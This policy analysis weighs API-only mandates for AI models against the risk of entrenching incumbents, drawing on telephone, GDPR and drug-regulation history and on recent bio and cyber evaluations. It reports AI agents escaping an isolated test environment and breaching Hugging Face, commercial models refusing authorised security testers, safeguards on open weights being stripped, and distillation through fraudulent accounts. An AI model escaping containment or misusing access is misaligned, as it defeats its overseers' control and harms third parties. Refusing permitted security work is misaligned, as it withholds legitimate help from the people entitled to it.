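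Registration doesn't fully explain this, because the Justice Department was also suing AT&T and computers were changing what an office switchboard could do. AT&T's late start also helped its rivals. No market-share series in these accounts separates the causes. The best reading is that lifting the ban was necessary for competition in equipment but didn't quickly end AT&T's lead. The same may be true of open weights, which so far have brought in many new suppliers, while the leading developers still earn most of the revenue.

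The FCC postponed the start of registration to June 1977, more than 28 years after Hush-A-Phone complained. For most of that time, AT&T didn't have to prove that any particular device was dangerous. A government that adopted an API-only mandate as a precaution could avoid part of this problem by giving the rule an expiry date, so that its supporters would have to justify it again.

In 2001 the FCC transferred responsibility for the technical criteria for terminal equipment to a private council sponsored by two industry associations, according to the Federal Register's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001). Standards can therefore remain in use after the dispute that produced them ends, though companies that help to write a standard may shape it to suit their products.

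### What GDPR did to vendors and apps

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with personal data, but businesses that met the new duties could keep selling their products in the same way.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Websites use these vendors for tasks such as advertising and measuring visits. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came among vendors that handled personal data, and Google and Facebook gained relative share.

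A website owner that is held responsible for its vendors has good reason to drop an obscure one and keep Google, whether or not Google is more careful. The bank's compliance officer who avoids an open model after an official warning is acting on similar caution. This caution can favour large suppliers even when compliance costs little.

The overall increase in concentration faded by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators watched most closely. The study therefore shows that a privacy rule can increase concentration quickly, but not that the increase will last across a whole market. The law was also meant to cause part of the 15% fall in vendors per page, since fewer vendors means fewer companies collecting visitors' data.

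Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

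The counts of departures and launches are stronger evidence than the estimate of consumers' losses. Consumers lose little when an unused app disappears, so a fall of a third in the number of apps may overstate the immediate harm. The missing launches matter more. If nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, halving the number of launches also means losing some successes. The estimate of that loss depends on the model's assumptions and leaves out the value of privacy.

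Neither study is a close match for an API-only mandate. A vendor could comply with the GDPR by changing how it handled data, and an app developer could stop collecting personal data altogether. An open-weight developer under a mandate could stay in business only by becoming a host or publishing weaker models.

### What the 1962 drug law did

Congress tightened American drug regulation in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Manufacturers already had to show that a new drug was safe. The new law also required them to prove in well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and to wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve it.

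Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, examined how FDA regulation affected innovation at pharmaceutical companies of different sizes. Small companies became much less productive in research. Large companies' productivity fell more moderately, and they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost. In this study, regulation left the incumbents better off even though it also hindered their own research, which is an example of raising rivals' costs.

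In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 drug amendments, and he concluded that consumers lost on balance. But introductions had started falling before 1962, so the law can't have caused the whole decline. A count of new drugs also doesn't distinguish breakthroughs from useless drugs.

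There is good evidence that many drugs sold before the 1962 law did not work. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review products approved between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to prove only safety. By 1984 the agency had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective. Patients had been paying for these drugs, and some had probably taken them in place of a treatment that worked. The 1962 law improved information about drugs more clearly than it improved their safety. The United States had already kept thalidomide off the general market under the older law, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to accept the manufacturer's evidence.

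Thomas's result and the FDA's count can both be right. The amendments removed hundreds of ineffective products and also strengthened large manufacturers, so evidence of entrenchment isn't enough to show that a safety rule was a mistake.

### A cost to meet or a way of selling to give up

A compliance cost that doesn't depend on sales burdens small companies most. If a rule costs $2 million per product, it adds $2 per customer for a company with a million customers and $100 for one with 20,000. Lawmakers can reduce this burden by exempting small companies from some duties, as California's SB 53 does, or by paying for required tests.

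Unlike a compliance cost, a ban on a form of distribution applies no matter how much money a company has. AT&T's rule would have stopped Carter from selling the Carterfone even if he had been rich, and a rule against publishing weights would bind well-funded developers too. Exemptions for small developers are also less useful under a ban. A dangerous model poses the same risk whether a small developer or a large one publishes it, so exempting small developers would defeat the ban's purpose.

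An API-only mandate would combine both effects. A developer that now publishes weights could sell access instead, but would have to pay to run a service. The GDPR and drug studies are a reasonable guide to the effect of that cost, and they suggest that small developers would suffer most. Companies of any size that host, modify or privately run somebody else's open model would lose the product itself. The telephone ban is a better guide for them, because the companies it affected needed permission to connect, which only the incumbent could give.

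The studies also differ on how long the effects last. Website owners returned to using more vendors within months, but telephone equipment makers couldn't adapt in that way and had to win a series of legal cases. This is a reason to expect a ban on publishing weights to protect incumbents for longer than a fixed cost would.

### Where the telephone comparison fails

The FCC's solution may not carry over to AI, mainly because nobody can recall a published model file. The FCC could let equipment onto the network and correct mistakes afterwards, since AT&T could disconnect a faulty telephone. The Academy's panel could also define harm in terms of voltage and signal strength, which it thought people with ordinary technical training could understand and act on. It is much harder to measure whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, and that depends on the user as well as the model.

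AT&T also owned most of the network, and customers who disliked its rules had nowhere else to go. The leading AI developers compete with one another, so an API-only mandate would probably raise prices less than AT&T's ban did. But open-weight models replace the incumbents' products, whereas a Hush-A-Phone only improved a telephone that the customer still rented from AT&T. An AI incumbent therefore has more to gain from keeping open models off the market than AT&T had from banning telephone attachments.

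AT&T also wrote its own ban. In the Carterfone ruling, the FCC distinguished between a company's own rules, which the FCC could declare unlawful from the day they took effect, and rules it had prescribed, which companies had to follow. An API-only mandate would come from Congress or a regulator, so a start-up that lost its market could not expect to win the way Carter did and would have to persuade the government to change the law.

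## Whether hosting reduces risk enough to justify concentrated access

The strongest reply to the entrenchment argument starts from the fact that nobody can recall a published model. A supporter of an API-only mandate can accept that it would raise prices and make customers more dependent, but still believe that having a few overly powerful companies is less dangerous than letting anyone privately run a model that could help an attacker cause mass casualties.

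### What a host can do that a publisher can't

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, points out that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model.

That permanence makes mistakes harder to correct. A host that underestimates a model can tighten its filters the next day, but a publisher can do little more than warn people. A government that restricts open weights unnecessarily can repeal the rule, though the telephone case shows that this may take decades. The difficulty of undoing a release is a good reason for caution while the evidence is uncertain. But harmless models are just as hard to recall, so this difficulty can't justify a ban without some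 evidence that a particular class of model is dangerous.

The safety case also depends on whether attackers gain more than defenders from wide access. The industry's open-weights letter claimed that defenders gain more. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei answered that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He worried that a capable enough model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. He wrote that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

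Computer security has a similar imbalance. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that attackers can reuse a working exploit indefinitely and need only one weakness, while defenders have to cover them all. But defenders can also run a strong model on their own code and fix the flaws before attackers find them. If the strongest models are available only from hosts that give defenders early access, even a few months' head start is useful.

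A few months would be worth much less in biology, because nobody can build defences against a new pandemic in that time. If Amodei is right about biology, his argument supports a restriction that lasts for years, but only weakly supports a rule that delays open release until the next foreign model appears.

Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, but that cheap models running locally could help defenders with little money check messages for phishing and review security logs. This is a good argument against restricting modest open models, which a mandate with a high threshold would not cover. It is a weaker argument for making the most powerful models downloadable.

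### How researchers and the US government judged the risk in 2024

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step test of marginal risk. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, assesses how large the risk is without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

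Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the danger, though they did not call the studies wrong. One common gap was in the comparison with what people could already do. A model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

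They then assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically searches for security flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people were already fine-tuning open image models to depict particular victims, and many of those models could run on a laptop or phone. A mandate on the most capable models would therefore not have covered the open models with the clearest record of harm in 2024, which were far too small.

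Kapoor and colleagues test an open model's risk by comparing it with an alternative, so the result depends on the alternative chosen. For an API-only mandate, the relevant alternative is the same model on a host's servers. They warned against assuming that the hosted version would be safe, since users get past API safeguards too. They also said that their test doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

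The US government reached a similar view that summer. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked the Commerce Department to report on open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the result on 30 July 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA (2024) chose monitoring and presented this as a judgement about the systems then available. It advised against restrictions "at this time" but wanted the government to remain able to restrict certain classes of weights later.

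Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of cyber risk depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved. By late 2026, there was much more evidence for questioning both assumptions. Researchers had also tested the biological threat in a laboratory.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 people access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.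 The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The trial is especially relevant to a mandate because the models ran without safety classifiers, so participants had roughly the help they would have received from open-weight models of the same strength.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, this isn't strong evidence that AI made no difference. The uncertainty range runs from about a quarter as many successes with AI as without it to 2.6 times as many. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

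Smaller measures mostly favoured the AI group. In growing cells, 68.8% of that group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added a pooled analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

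The participants' experience suggests why the help was modest. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models look much stronger on written tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and on laboratory troubleshooting, with a lead of up to 60% over AISI's expert baseline on such questions. But a novice may not be able to recognise a wrong answer or carry out a correct one.

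The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. It doesn't address Amodei's worry, which is about stronger models. It also didn't test people with laboratory training, who can judge a model's advice better, or include the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

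A mandate adopted now would also come too late to restrict models as strong as those in the trial. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by about four months in general capability, so people have probably been able to download rough equivalents for some time. The biosecurity benefit of a mandate would come from keeping the weights of later models off the internet, and there seems to be no published trial of how much 2026 models help novices in a laboratory.

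### How far open models trail in cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent and more worrying. AISI compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

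| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models from January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | Not named | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
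| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Not named | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is a reason not to assume that the gap will keep closing. Open models did better on short tasks than on long attacks, a difference that AISI's estimate of four to seven months doesn't show. However, AISI treats its results from cyber ranges, which tested the long attacks, as weaker evidence because it used fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

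Cost won't deter many attackers. At advertised prices, a full run through a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested a stronger open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was at the centre of the July dispute. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% against 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, which the best comparison models did on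 an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes' overall estimate of K3's ability is uncertain because it relies on a single benchmark.

Closed models have since improved further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The models had to find their own way in because AISI had planted no route into the network. The range took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the range had no human defenders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National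 Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model with the same skills would appear between March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI said its lag estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps closed models have made since April.

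Real attacks are harder to attribute to open models. In October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These events show that AI is already helping attackers. To count them as marginal risk from open weights, an investigator would have to show that the attackers used open models and could not have done as well with hosted ones.

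### Whether safeguards survive publication

Attackers who use hosted models have to get past the host's protections, which are largely missing from downloaded models. A developer can still train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. In AISI's own tests of open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally, but the testers got past its refusals with little effort. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

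The American models averaged 76.2% on the capability tests with their system-level safeguards disabled, but the public versions have them switched on. An attacker may therefore get more help from a weaker open model that rarely refuses than from a stronger hosted model that usually does. This difference in refusals is the best evidence that a mandate would reduce risk.

The evidence is about what developers do now, and it would be weaker if one of them published a strong model whose safeguards were hard to remove. Hosting also doesn't guarantee protection. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that users could weaken a hosted model's safeguards if the host allowed fine-tuning.

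Strict filters also hinder security work. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial models regularly refuse to help security testers attack systems they have written permission to attack. It says running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work.

### How hosted models leak

Hosting contains a model only if the host can keep out people it has decided to exclude, which is hard. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. MiniMax collected over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. They bought access from resellers that ran networks of fake accounts and replaced each account Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

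The exchanges were spread over about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. Anthropic noticed the pattern only by looking across many accounts. A single criminal would leave no such pattern, although a classifier might still block the criminal's requests.

The campaigns also make hosting less effective at keeping a model's capabilities private. If a developer trains a new model on Claude's answers and publishes it, part of what Anthropic withheld ends up online. Anthropic says that a model built this way is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. How much of Claude's ability the new model acquires is disputed, and the evidence for the campaigns comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three developers.

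Still, Anthropic could respond in ways that a publisher couldn't. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release. Anthropic could close accounts, tighten checks and warn other hosts, which slows copying but doesn't stop it.

A host can also lose control of the model itself. The attackers who broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own AI agents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the breach happened while it was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to Mishcon de Reya, the models escaped their isolated test environment through a flaw in supporting software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem.

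OpenAI's technical report in August was more damaging. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to Underhill's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026), an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

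An API-only mandate would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI had neither published the model nor offered it through an API. Mishcon de Reya concludes that if the threat includes governments, insiders or a laboratory that switches off its own safeguards, restricting what defenders can use adds almost nothing to safety. That is convincing for those threats, but the firm also accepts that keeping weights private makes attacks harder for less sophisticated attackers, who are far more numerous. If OpenAI had published the weights of that internal model, anyone with enough hardware could have repeated the attack on a target of their choice.

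The incident supports rules on how companies test and secure their models more than it supports either side of the debate over open weights. But it weakens the argument that the public should trust a few hosts with dangerous models because those hosts are unusually careful. Theft is a related weakness, since someone who steals a private model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads a public model's.

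### An invented cost-benefit calculation

Mishcon de Reya argues that keeping weights private delays the long-term outcome without changing it. Whether the delay justifies concentrated access depends on how long it lasts and how much harm it prevents. The following figures are invented.

Suppose that publishing a certain kind of model would cause $30 billion more expected harm a year than only hosting it, for example through a 1% annual chance of a $3 trillion disaster. A two-year API-only mandate that costs $1 billion a month in lost competition would cost $24 billion in total. The mandate would prevent the extra harm only until a developer it doesn't cover publishes an equivalent model.

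| How long the rule delays public availability | Harm avoided | Cost to competition | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $0 | $24 billion | Loss of $24 billion |
| 4 months | $10 billion | $24 billion | Loss of $14 billion |
| 7 months | $17.5 billion | $24 billion | Loss of $6.5 billion |
| 9.6 months | $24 billion | $24 billion | Break-even |
| The full 2 years | $60 billion | $24 billion | Gain of $36 billion |

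The rule fails with a four-month delay but easily passes with a two-year delay. Each month of real delay avoids $2.5 billion of harm and costs $1 billion, so the loss in the four-month case comes from keeping the rule in force after an equivalent model is online. If the government lifted the rule at that point, the four-month case would cost $4 billion and avoid $10 billion of harm.

The estimate of harm is just as important and much harder to make. The four-month rule would be worthwhile only if expected harm exceeded $72 billion a year, while a two-year delay would need only $12 billion. If the yearly chance of the $3 trillion disaster were 0.3% instead of 1%, expected harm would fall to $9 billion and even the two-year delay would not be worthwhile. No experiment can distinguish between probabilities that small. The competition figure is also debatable, because part of it is money that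 would move from customers to hosts, and an analyst who counted only waste would use a smaller number.

Security failures at hosts also reduce the benefit. If theft, fraudulent accounts and careless testing would still cause a third of the harm even with hosting, the mandate could prevent only $20 billion a year, and the break-even delay would rise from 9.6 months to 14.4.

How long a mandate would delay public access depends mainly on foreign developers. In AISI's tests, open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months without any mandate, so that figure doesn't measure the delay a mandate would add. An American mandate would delay access only when an American developer was about to publish a model stronger than any foreign one people could download. The strongest open-weight models are currently Chinese, so an American rule belongs near the top row of the table.

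Foreign models would also hold down prices, so a rule that did almost nothing for safety might do little harm to competition either. The worst combination would be an American mandate with a ban on Chinese models. Legitimate businesses would obey the ban and pay the full $24 billion, while criminals would keep downloading the files. Stout doubts that the government could stop even ordinary users, since putting a developer on the Entity List doesn't prevent Americans from downloading a model it has already published.

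The trade-off would be very different if Beijing used its proposed export controls to stop Chinese developers from publishing their strongest models. An American mandate might then delay public access for years, but the shortage of alternatives would also make the mandate far more profitable for the remaining companies.

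## Rules that might protect safety with less concentration

There are ways to control dangerous models besides an API-only mandate. Three questions help compare how the alternatives affect competition: which developers bear the burden, whether a developer may still publish weights, and what limits a host's power over its customers. The table applies these questions to the EU's AI Act, the voluntary testing framework that the White House showed to AI companies in August 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives.

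| Rule | Who bears the burden | Can a developer still publish weights? | What limits a host's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All developers of general-purpose models, with fewer duties for smaller open-source ones | Yes, but developers of the largest models must reduce risks they can't monitor after release | Hosts must document their models for business customers but needn't serve them |
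| US testing framework, as reported | Developers of the strongest closed American models | Yes, without a test | Nothing reported |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Mainly companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI in three years | Yes, after publishing a risk report, unless an emergency order forbids it | Hosts must publish their general restrictions but needn't serve anyone |

### The EU's open-source exemption

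Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The first two duties don't apply to a developer that uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, but the other two still do.

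The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, so Llama 3.1 was too small for the Californian bill but is well above the European threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack, whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model poses no such risk despite its size.

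None of this forbids open release, but Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release. A developer that hosts its model can comply within hours, while one that has published the weights can only take down its own copy. Open release would stay practical above the threshold if the Commission accepted that as enough. If it expected publishers to guarantee a recall, the Act would work as an API-only mandate for the largest models.

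The exemption also depends on the licence. The Commission's 2025 guidelines deny it to models whose licences forbid commercial use or add restrictions for companies with many users. Z.ai's security review for its largest commercial customers would probably disqualify GLM-5.3 as well. Among open releases above 20 billion parameters, the Manhattan Institute found that 81% of Chinese models use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones. The exemption is therefore likely to help Chinese developers more often than American ones.

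The guidelines give more useful protection to companies that adapt models. A company that fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most start-ups building on Qwen or Kimi will use far less.

### The American testing framework

The White House described its framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. As of 13 October, the administration still hadn't published it, and it was unclear which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The details below come from press reports that rely mostly on anonymous sources.

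The White House's AI vetting policy focuses on American developers' top products and leaves out open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it cited in Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). A company would submit a closed model if benchmark tests showed "state-of-the-art" cyber ability, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relays American reports. Key4biz's *AI, la Casa Bianca sceglie una linea selettiva* reported that several agencies, including the National Security Agency, would set the thresholds, and that the government would have up to 30 days to finish its review. Xinhua described the exemption as covering American open-weight models, but The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that it covers Chinese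 ones too.

This voluntary review is almost the reverse of an API-only mandate, because the leading hosts bear the cost of testing and may wait a month before a launch, while a developer that publishes weights does neither. Some industry representatives told American reporters that releasing a model without review would be risky, so the leading hosts probably can't treat it as optional.

The exemption also leaves open-weight models untested before release, and nobody can undo that release. American officials can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but by then they can only warn people about it. Xinhua reported that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. That would help if officials learned of the jump before publication, but they could learn of it only from the developer. Amodei had asked for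 mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, and The Straits Times called the exemption a setback for him.

Reviews might still help the hosts, because a bank that has to justify its suppliers may prefer a model the government has examined, and an open-weight developer outside the programme has no such review to show. It is unclear from the reports whether an open developer may volunteer for review. Allowing this would be an easy way to remove the disadvantage.

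### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as a developer grows.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and report serious incidents to the government, normally within 72 hours |
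| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, register, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed assessor to judge, at least every six months, whether the plan and safeguards are adequate |

A developer moves up a tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds, with its affiliates included. A well-funded laboratory that gives its models away could therefore spend billions and stay in the lightest tier, while Meta's advertising revenue would count toward its revenue threshold. The Commerce Department may raise the thresholds but not lower them. SB 1047, by contrast, set the same terms for every developer that met its $100 million threshold.

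The bill neither bans open release nor exempts it. Publishing the weights of a model that a company already hosts can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report including any assessment of catastrophic risk. No one has to approve the report. The duty to secure weights applies only to "nonpublic" ones, so a developer doesn't have to secure weights it publishes. The bill also settles a question that SB 1047 left unclear by having licensed assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very large developer could count the benefits of openness.

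Small companies that modify open models face more uncertainty. The 10^26 figure includes the original training run and any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a start-up becomes a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning a downloaded model of that size, and could then be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting rules. It could also mean that only the company's own computing power counts. The EU's one-third rule avoids this ambiguity, and Congress could copy it.

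The power closest to an API-only mandate is in section 8. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could restrict it, including through "particular means or channels of access". That wording would let the Secretary stop a developer from publishing weights while leaving the hosted version on sale. A provisional order could last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would take a new finding based on current facts. The government would therefore have to justify a restriction again to keep it in place, a protection that AT&T's critics lacked for decades.

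An order would also apply to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the files could still use them, so Section 8 is effective against an open model only before release.

The section would also limit the government's power over hosts by making its procedure the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June would probably have to follow this procedure, unless officials gave another reason. However, courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company could lose its product for weeks before a judge considered the case.

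The bill does much less about the hosts' own power. Each model report must state the restrictions that apply generally, and a developer may not knowingly mislead readers about them. This could deter hidden limits like those on Fable 5, but it wouldn't help a customer like Cursor whose supplier decides to end its contract.

### Whether assessors would become a bottleneck

The Commerce Department would license the private assessors, who must show they are independent of the AI industry. Very few might qualify, since most people who understand the strongest models work for the companies that build them. The opinion newsletter amuse on X compares the danger to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, each appointment takes nine months, and an engineer whose design fails never learns why.

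The comparison overstates what the July text would do. Only very large developers need a licensed assessor, as the newsletter acknowledges, so a shortage would first affect OpenAI and Google. The yearly audits of large developers require a competent, independent firm, but not a licensed one. A release doesn't have to wait for the assessor's report. The duty to hire an assessor starts a year after the department licenses one with capacity to take on work, so it can't begin while none exists.

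Timing could still favour the incumbents. After that first year, a company that grows into the top tier has only 90 days to hire an assessor or face fines, and the established companies may already have hired those available. The assessors' methods could also favour incumbents. If the department licensed only assessors who look for user monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model, a very large open developer would do badly however carefully it tested its models.

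The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to report every year on assessors' capacity and independence. The newsletter calls this useful but late, and suggests published waiting times, written reasons for adverse findings, and a right to carry evidence from one assessor to another. A more direct way to deal with the deadline would be to let a new entrant to the top tier wait until an assessor is free.

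The bill's text may still change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill after Democrats won both chambers and might proceed without Obernolte. The July version would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. California's SB 53 is one of the laws it targets, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The reworked version would reportedly override only weaker state laws.

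### The same tests for open and hosted models

If applied evenly, Amodei's July proposal would require every sufficiently capable model to pass the same tests before release. This answers part of the entrenchment objection, because the leading companies would face the strictest scrutiny and no business model would be illegal. Whether it answers the rest depends on what the testers measure.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tester measures what share of a set of cyberattacks someone could complete with a model as released, and the limit is 20%. A host's safeguards stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Attackers strip most of the safeguards from published weights, so the remaining ones stop only 10%.

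| Attacks the model can complete without safeguards | Success rate when hosted | Success rate when published |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5%, passes | 13.5%, passes |
| 40% | 4%, passes | 36%, fails |
| 80% | 8%, passes | 72%, fails |

The hosted version always passes, since even a model that could complete every attack would score 10%. The published version passes only if the model can complete no more than about 22% of attacks without safeguards. Above that level, the test works as an API-only mandate, even though every developer takes the same test. Testers could instead switch off the host's safeguards too. The 40% model would then fail in both forms, and the public would lose a product that a host could have offered at a measured risk of 4%.

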